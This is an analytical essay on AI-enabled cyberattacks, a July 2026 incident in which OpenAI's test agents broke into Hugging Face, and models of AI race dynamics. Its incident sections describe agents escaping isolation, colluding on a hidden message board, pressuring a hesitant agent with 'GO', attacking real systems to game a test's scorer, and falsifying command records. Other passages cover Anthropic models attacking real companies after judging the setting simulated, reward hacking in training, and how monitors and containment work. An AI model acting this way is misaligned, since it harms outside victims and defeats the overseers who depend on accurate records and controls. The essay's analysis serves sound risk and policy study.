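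KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December, two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Several official reports of real attacks appeared close together in late November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Two of the four hit operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, but caused no major disruption. Italy's response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within hours. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized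 Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms.

Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted that skilled attacks would become easier to carry out and widespread. Their predictions about the character of the attacks were less accurate. They expected fine targeting, but many recent campaigns scan the internet for any system with a known weakness, and Google found that automated attacks leave noisy traces. They also worried that criminals would fool defenders' AI systems, whereas the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case fooled the AI they were using themselves.

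### What the incident counts measure

Supporters of putting misuse first can also point to a rapid rise in recorded AI incidents and hazards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), the World Internet Conference report that ranks misuse among today's most pressing concerns, cites an OECD monitor that recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 6,900, about 50% more than in 2025.

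The monitor's software collects news stories, classifies them and groups them into incidents. The total can therefore rise because AI does more harm, because journalists write more about AI, or because the monitor changes how it collects stories. The total also includes AI harms of every kind, from deepfake fraud to disputes over automated decisions, so most of the increase might have nothing to do with hacking.

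Even a complete and accurate count of incidents could not rank causes. The Uber crash would be one entry, whether one blames the disabled brake or the commercial pressure behind it. A small fraud and the airline breach would count equally. And a minister could not work out from the total how many incidents another million pounds would prevent.

The tracker of AI-assisted attacks is more relevant, with 80 reports for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It has the same weakness, because it counts only what somebody noticed and published, and only 57 of its 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. Its most useful figure is the share of cases in which AI did at least a good part of the attack by itself, which rose from 13 of 80 (16 per cent) in 2025 to 79 of 177 (45 per cent) in 2026. More press coverage of hacking in general would raise the total without changing this share,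 although reporters may find autonomous attacks more newsworthy, which would inflate it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that scams, blackmail and similar crimes using AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them) in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The count does not show how many of these flaws were found with AI's help.

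### Why misuse might come first

The case for prioritizing misuse can rest on identifiable victims rather than total harm. Investigators can usually name the victims of a cyberattack, and the victims have reasons to come forward, as several small Swiss companies did. Researchers, by contrast, still cannot agree on whether the political effects of social media feeds have harmed anyone, let alone whom.

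The defences are also familiar. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers got in through missing passwords, badly configured systems and login details that programmers had left in published code. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing updates, restricting access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs. Good defences may also limit the damage from accidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, so money spent on them can reduce more than one kind of risk.

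Defenders can quickly learn whether a defence works. A bank can hire testers to attack its network before and after a change and get an answer within weeks, which is impossible with a treaty. But attackers get quick feedback too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its tools, and rebuilt the tools until the products no longer recognised them. Defences that recognise a particular tool therefore soon stop working. Fixing the flaw a tool exploits should last longer, because rewriting the tool does not bring the flaw back.

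The same group is relevant to Kilian's claim about international security because it targeted ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A state using AI to spy on its enemy's weapons suppliers in wartime is much stronger evidence on that subject than the World Internet Conference's ranking of civilian risks.

Attackers' abilities are also growing quickly. AISI measures how long a task can be, in human experts' time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how fast that length doubles: every eight months as of November 2025, and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Over a year, these multiply the length by

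2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These figures describe what models can do in tests, and the harm on record is still mostly stolen data, unauthorised payments and services that went down for a while. The argument from severity is therefore partly a forecast, though one with better measurements behind it than any forecast about trust between states. (Experts' estimates of the danger from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks come later.)

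### The balance between attack and defence

The structural reply is that these attacks are symptoms of a change across society, in which AI has made attacking easier for everyone while defending has become easier more slowly, or only for some. Kilian could classify all AI-enabled cyberattacks as structural risks on these grounds, as the paper already does with AI-designed biological weapons.

A little arithmetic shows what is right about this. An attack pays if

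p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G is what the attacker gains from a success and c is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and works one time in ten. It pays only against victims who can yield more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, any victim worth more than $1,000 becomes a target. Nobody has become greedier, and the NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. Arresting one gang does little about this, because every other gang can do the same sum.

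The equation also shows why ordinary defences matter so much. If better security cuts the chance of success from one in ten to one in a hundred, the threshold rises from $1,000 back to $10,000, and many small firms are out of danger again.

AI companies can make attacks harder, but only for attackers who depend on their services. In 2025 the espionage group's requests went through Anthropic's servers, so the company could ban the accounts. By late 2026, according to the NCSC, attackers could combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Some of the models in the system Google found ran on local machines, where no company can block a request. Thousands of possible victims therefore have to do more of the work of defence themselves.

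Many of those victims are badly protected, and the structural explanation is strongest on this point. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to long-standing weaknesses. A company that spends less on security saves money every year, but other people bear much of the loss when it is breached. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations.

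AI may not always favour attackers. The long-run balance between attack and defence, which Brundage and colleagues discussed, is still unsettled. A software maker can search its own code with the same tools that attackers use, and a single fix can then protect every customer who installs it. Large central defences have a similar advantage. Google's spam filter, for example, protects people who know nothing about spam. In *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the NI Cyber Security Centre expects defences to improve in future but attacks to become easier in the near term.

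So far, software makers seem to be finding new flaws much faster than criminals are using them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The increase in attacks that the NCSC announced three weeks later involved old weaknesses. If both observations are right, the immediate problem is that organisations are slow to install existing fixes.

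### Does the structural reply change what anyone should do?

The choice of which risk to prioritise hardly affects what a single organisation should do. A hospital's IT manager should install updates whether the danger is a criminal or a shift in the balance between attack and defence. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists rapid patching of critical infrastructure among its measures against misuse.

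The reply makes more difference for a government. When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The system that Google found did this automatically and then attacked organisations that had not yet updated. After the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, though most did not work. The NCSC had told organisations in May to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record, and by December it wanted them to install fixes within hours.

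Official advice to install updates is decades old, and the NCSC's chief executive complains of vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". More advice would probably achieve little. A government that takes the structural reply seriously would ask why firms ignore the advice, and might make software makers liable for negligent security, require automatic updates, or pay for new equipment at hospitals and water companies that cannot otherwise stop using old machines. These measures change incentives, as Kilian recommends. They are also fairly ordinary domestic policy, and none needs an agreement between great powers or a search for unknown risks.

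Early access for defenders is a clearer example of a measure that works on the balance. Anthropic gave a strong version of Mythos Preview to the participants in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.5 Cyber model only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Such a programme catches no criminals, but it gives defenders time. It protects an organisation fully only if

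head start > time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix

AI can help find and fix software flaws faster, but a hospital that has to test every update on its scanners may still need months to install a fix. The head start may also be short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, but by May GPT-5.5 was completing AISI's simulated attack on a company as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

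Early access for defenders can even make organisations that are slow to install fixes less safe. When a defender finds a flaw, the published fix gives attackers a hint about how to break into systems that have not installed it. A small water company may have been safer when nobody knew about an old flaw than it is once the flaw is public and still unfixed on its machines. A government that sees the problem only as bad actors with better tools might spend its next million on finding more flaws. If it also considered the balance between attack and defence, it would have reason to spend the money on installing fixes instead, at least until the slowest essential services can keep up.

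Domestic rules have much less influence over how long the head start lasts. A company gives up sales while it restricts its best model, and the restriction stops being useful once a rival offers a similar model to everyone.

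## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents: an accident with deeper causes?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI didn't realise what they had done until nine days after they took control of the first servers. The break-in counts as an accident in this debate, so it can be used to test Kilian's first premise, that structural forces drive accidents. The Uber crash supports the premise because investigators learned why engineers had switched off the brake. The break-in supports it too only if there are signs that OpenAI skipped a precaution because it feared falling behind its competitors.

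Most of the evidence comes from accounts published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days' work at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, though METR states that its report notes any important removals. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the evidence on both subjects comes mostly from OpenAI.

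### From a hacking test to a real attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands, so it switches off some of the usual safeguards. In the second week of July it launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended each one to work alone and without internet access.

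About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online, and by the next afternoon the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they reached 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained a limited amount of internal data and copied four private collections of code.

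Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to take control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. Staff investigated after a security alert that day, and on 20 July they connected the two events.

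METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored. Before joining the investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

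### What the models had learned

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, even if that behavior was cheating. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer system had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model in the break-in, and that the training had rewarded some of these attempts.

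That shows that the habit grew, but not that it caused the attack. An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closer to showing cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated situations, some of them based on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used one company's model, and another AI system simulated the results of that model's actions, so it doesn't show how much training contributed to OpenAI's accident.

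Better training would probably have made the attack less likely, but it is hard to rely on when so many agents are running. Some agents refused, including one that wrote that the others were "clearly unethical" and left. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Even if training had stopped nine-tenths of the 700 attackers, 70 would have carried on.

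### What the agents did to one another

There is strong evidence that communication made things worse. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. METR also saw agents risk failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. It thinks the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less certain why the agents cooperated. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training in which it taught agents to share work through an approved tool.

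Agents can also do worse work in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and then a team of one manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to weigh missed cases against cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often and were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it would harm patients, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across five models, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents.

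The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The size of the problem is hard to predict, though. When the task was recommending news articles instead, the same model's team did only 3 points worse than a single agent.

This study has limited bearing on the break-in. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, in teams that the researchers had set up. Their agents did too little about dangers outside their own tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents went far beyond what they had been assigned. OpenAI also couldn't have appointed a safety lead for a team it didn't know existed. The remedy at the group level would have been to keep the agents apart, because without a message board there would have been no group of 700. But a single agent can still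 do damage, as Anthropic's own accidents show.

### A test that some agents could not pass

No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators say some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

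Removing all 198 tasks would probably have prevented most of the activity, but some of them may be very hard rather than impossible, and OpenAI needs very hard tasks to measure its strongest models. A better remedy is to let an agent report that a task looks impossible and stop without being penalised, which OpenAI says it is now training its models to do.

### The warnings OpenAI had

The evidence about company practice is the most damaging, and much of it comes from OpenAI itself. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took the service offline,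 which happened to erase the board, then made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

If OpenAI had kept the tests switched off until someone had put these reports together, the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened that month. Diffusion of responsibility may describe OpenAI's staff better than its agents, since several teams each held part of the evidence. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published who knew what or why the on-call staff let the June run continue.

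OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. A warning also achieves little if the people who receive it let the run continue, as happened in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have stopped the June run, because that alarm was real.

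California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says that it is working on the problem and that every major AI company faces it. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

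### Could anyone have foreseen it?

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and parts of it were. A decade ago, OpenAI itself described a boat-racing program that collected points by circling instead of finishing the race. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues showed that teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did, and a 2025 review listed collusion among the ways groups of agents might fail.

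But these warnings did not amount to a forecast. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she still had wrong after OpenAI's first announcement, including the number of agents, their motive and their readiness to make sacrifices for one another. She studies such risks professionally, so a government's horizon scanners probably would not have done much better.

Anyone who expected only that a model trained to hack might cheat on a hacking test had reason to isolate it properly, watch it and decide in advance when to stop the run. Those precautions work against one agent looking for answers or 700 looking for clues. A half-right warning would therefore have pointed to the right remedy, unlike Pariser's warning about social media feeds. By July, OpenAI's staff had already seen the message board, so the company no longer had to predict anything. The incident is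 poor evidence for spending more on the search for unknown risks, and much better evidence for making companies act on what they find.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

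The three models reacted differently. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

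Qiao and colleagues distinguish the two companies' cases because OpenAI's model got around controls, while Anthropic's went through an opening that someone had left. At first Anthropic also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later it no longer thought operations were the whole explanation, and added that the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and acted recklessly in pursuit of a narrow task. Still, none of the three break-ins would have happened if somebody had checked that the internet connection was closed.

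### Was competition behind it?

Two leading companies ran hacking tests without adequate monitoring within a few months of each other. By late July, METR had also documented dozens of other cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such widespread problems suggest a common cause, which may be competition. The cause could also be that the companies train similar systems by similar methods, in which case they would have the same problems even without rivals.

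The most suggestive evidence comes from Anthropic, which admits that by spring 2026 it was producing new training tasks "faster than our systems could vet them". Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some problems its monitors flagged. Both are what one would expect of a company in a hurry. But Anthropic doesn't say why it was hurrying, and a company with no competitors might also rush to finish a promising product.

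There is even less evidence in OpenAI's case. Neither its account nor METR's shows that anyone left out a monitor or restarted a test because a competitor was close behind. That may be because nobody has looked. METR's questions concerned the agents, and a company has little reason to volunteer such a motive. California's lawsuit could uncover evidence if the court makes OpenAI hand over internal messages. For now, structural pressure is a plausible explanation of the break-in, but there is no direct evidence for it, so the break-in supports Kilian's argument less than the Uber crash does.

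### Containment or a slower pace

Even if competition did contribute, it might not be the best place to intervene. Suppose that a break-in like this requires four failures: a model that is willing to attack, a way out of the test, a monitor that misses it, and staff who let the run continue. The chance of a break-in is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the chance of one failure, given the ones before it. A monitor that catches nine cases in ten, where previously there was none, cuts P by 90 per cent. Competition isn't a fifth failure on this list, but it can make all four more likely, because people in a hurry check less. If it raised each chance by a fifth, P would be 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1 times as high, and removing the pressure completely would roughly halve the risk. These numbers are invented, but the monitor would remain the better choice unless competition had a much larger effect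 than this, and a company can install one within months.

OpenAI's changes mostly follow this logic. It has moved risky tests to more isolated computers, put separate barriers between them and the internet, and begun using its own models to look for weaknesses. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. It also paused some training while it did this work. With several barriers, a single mistake no longer lets a model out, provided that the barriers don't share a weakness.

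Anthropic's experience suggests that slowing down helps only with the problems people use the extra time to look for. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These efforts may well have prevented worse behaviour, but they did not reveal the open internet connection because, according to Anthropic, they missed evaluations.

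The first of two arguments for going further than containment is that containment may stop working. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. METR found false records of commands that agents had run in at least 96 of its transcripts. These were small tests, meant to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its own monitors read. But monitoring depends on accurate records, and Cotra worries that future agents will hide their actions from people too. She expects that within about six months of her August post, leading agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. That is one investigator's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, a slower pace would be worth much more than calculated above.

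The other argument concerns companies that take fewer precautions. OpenAI's new barriers protect Hugging Face only from OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Common rules for dangerous tests would address part of this problem without slowing developers much. Anthropic already asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate the models, confirm that each task has a solution and end any run that goes out of bounds. A government could require the same of every developer.

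An agreement to develop more slowly requires a much larger sacrifice. Anthropic distinguishes between a single company putting safety before speed and a whole industry doing so under rules that outsiders can verify. It supports the industry-wide approach as soon as possible, but says this needs coordination between government and industry. OpenAI reports that its security work has come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepts such delays alone can't be sure that its competitors will do the same.

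## The race between AI developers and between states

A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. That worry drives race dynamics, in which each developer or state accepts more risk because it fears a rival will get ahead. Race dynamics are Kilian's leading example of a structural risk, so if extra money is ever better spent on structural work than on safeguards, it should be here.

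Many people believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, argues that competitors end up investing less in safety than they would all prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. This argument doesn't rest on measurements, but a short mathematical model makes it precise enough to test.

### Two teams and one prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

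µ sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, a team that takes no precautions can overtake any rival that takes all of them, but at 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

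If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 don't know how capable either of them is, and both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68 per cent of the time and its AI works in 80 per cent of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and after that both have reason to cut again.

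They stop when a further small cut gains nothing. With n teams, lowering s slightly raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

In the example, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained from taking risks. Both would gain from an agreement to be safe, but each would be tempted to break it.

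### Why knowing more can be worse

Suppose instead that both teams know both capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 0.5. The weaker team could then choose 0.05, score 0.55 and win. Its AI would almost certainly cause a disaster, but with enmity at its maximum, the weaker team prefers a 5 per cent chance of success to letting the leader succeed. To be sure of winning, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, which makes the chance of disaster 70 per cent.

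The leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a long lead can be careful, but a close race is very dangerous. The average gap between two random teams is a third, which makes the average chance of disaster 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when nobody knew anything.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the most risk, because they expect to lose otherwise. The table gives the chance of disaster in several versions of the example, all with µ = 1.

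| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams add danger in two ways. A team with four rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own lack of precautions. And when every team's capability is public, adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two. But if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that had no need to skimp on precautions.

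Halving the enmity helps in every column. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits. Such a promise has a similar effect to lowering enmity, because it makes losing the race less bad.

These percentages follow from the model's inputs and aren't estimates for real companies. The model also has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas companies release new AI models every few months and can learn from mistakes that don't kill anyone. It is useful for predicting the direction of changes in risk-taking, which should increase when people are behind or when the race is close.

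*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a little support to the prediction that developers who are behind will take more risks with safety. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. The experiment tested whether the level of risk, a player's own taste for risk or the state of the race drove unsafe choices, and found that falling behind did. The players had no safety team, regulator or customers, so real AI developers may behave differently.

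### What a delay buys

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that includes how long development takes. It follows three companies from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

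Gan gives two reasons why the companies move faster than is best for them as a group. Each wants to arrive first, and each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone. The race to be first accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk, or 44 per cent if the danger at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75 per cent.

The 75 per cent is an assumption rather than a finding. Gan took it and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. Because the model assumes a fast race, its results are not evidence that one is happening.

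Delay helps in the model because safety researchers learn something every month, and what they learn makes all later systems less dangerous. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only lengthen the time the world spends with a dangerous system. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training tasks is a small example of both possibilities, since it uncovered many faults but missed an open internet connection.

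Gan also finds that open publication would slow companies to the coordinated pace. This seems to contradict the earlier result about information, but the two models assume different kinds of sharing. In Armstrong's model, a team learns how far ahead its rival is but can't use the rival's work, so it has a target to beat. Gan assumes that every company publishes its discoveries immediately, so none can get ahead. Real releases fall well short of that, and, as Gan notes, published discoveries also reach foreign rivals. Openness may therefore slow a race while also, as Kilian fears, giving dangerous capabilities to people outside it.

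### Promises that depend on rivals

The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence about competition, because companies rarely admit that a rival made them less careful. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk is much better evidence. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure of safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

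Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

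It also lists promises that depend on where rivals stand, most of which apply only to models able to replace Anthropic's own researchers or greatly speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
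- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of the promises to delay in Anthropic's policy covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong's model. The match seems unlikely to be a coincidence, because Anthropic describes the problem in terms much like the model's. The policy does say that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases it doesn't list.

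Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. Mengesha favours public rules of the form "if this happens, we will do that", because they let others plan. But this rule loosened a commitment and did nothing to contain the harm once the other developer had gone ahead.

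This partly supports Kilian's first premise, that structural forces drive accidents. The policy shows that competition changed what a company was willing to promise, but not that the change has led to a less safe model, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A pledge that a company would have broken under pressure also offered less protection than it seemed to.

Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would make the world less safe, but its argument depends on the careful company making a large difference. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down partway to that pace. This lowers the risk, but by much less than a rule for every company would. Gan warns that this result depends on how the prize works and that rivals may not respond this way.

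### OpenAI slows down

The race is not irresistible, since OpenAI twice stopped work on its best models in 2026 while competitors carried on. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and had put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

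OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests check whether a model does what its developers intend. The problems reportedly included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, although the sacrifices were modest. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Both pauses also followed security failures, one of which had already made headlines, so OpenAI had to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits.

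A company also has selfish reasons not to sell a model that deceives people. Car buyers pay for safety, and a business that hands its accounts to an AI agent wants the agent to follow its instructions. Competition can push companies to provide the safety their customers want, but it works against safety when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did with Hugging Face, which wasn't a party to OpenAI's test. The shelved model is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that its customers would never notice.

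### An agreement to go slower

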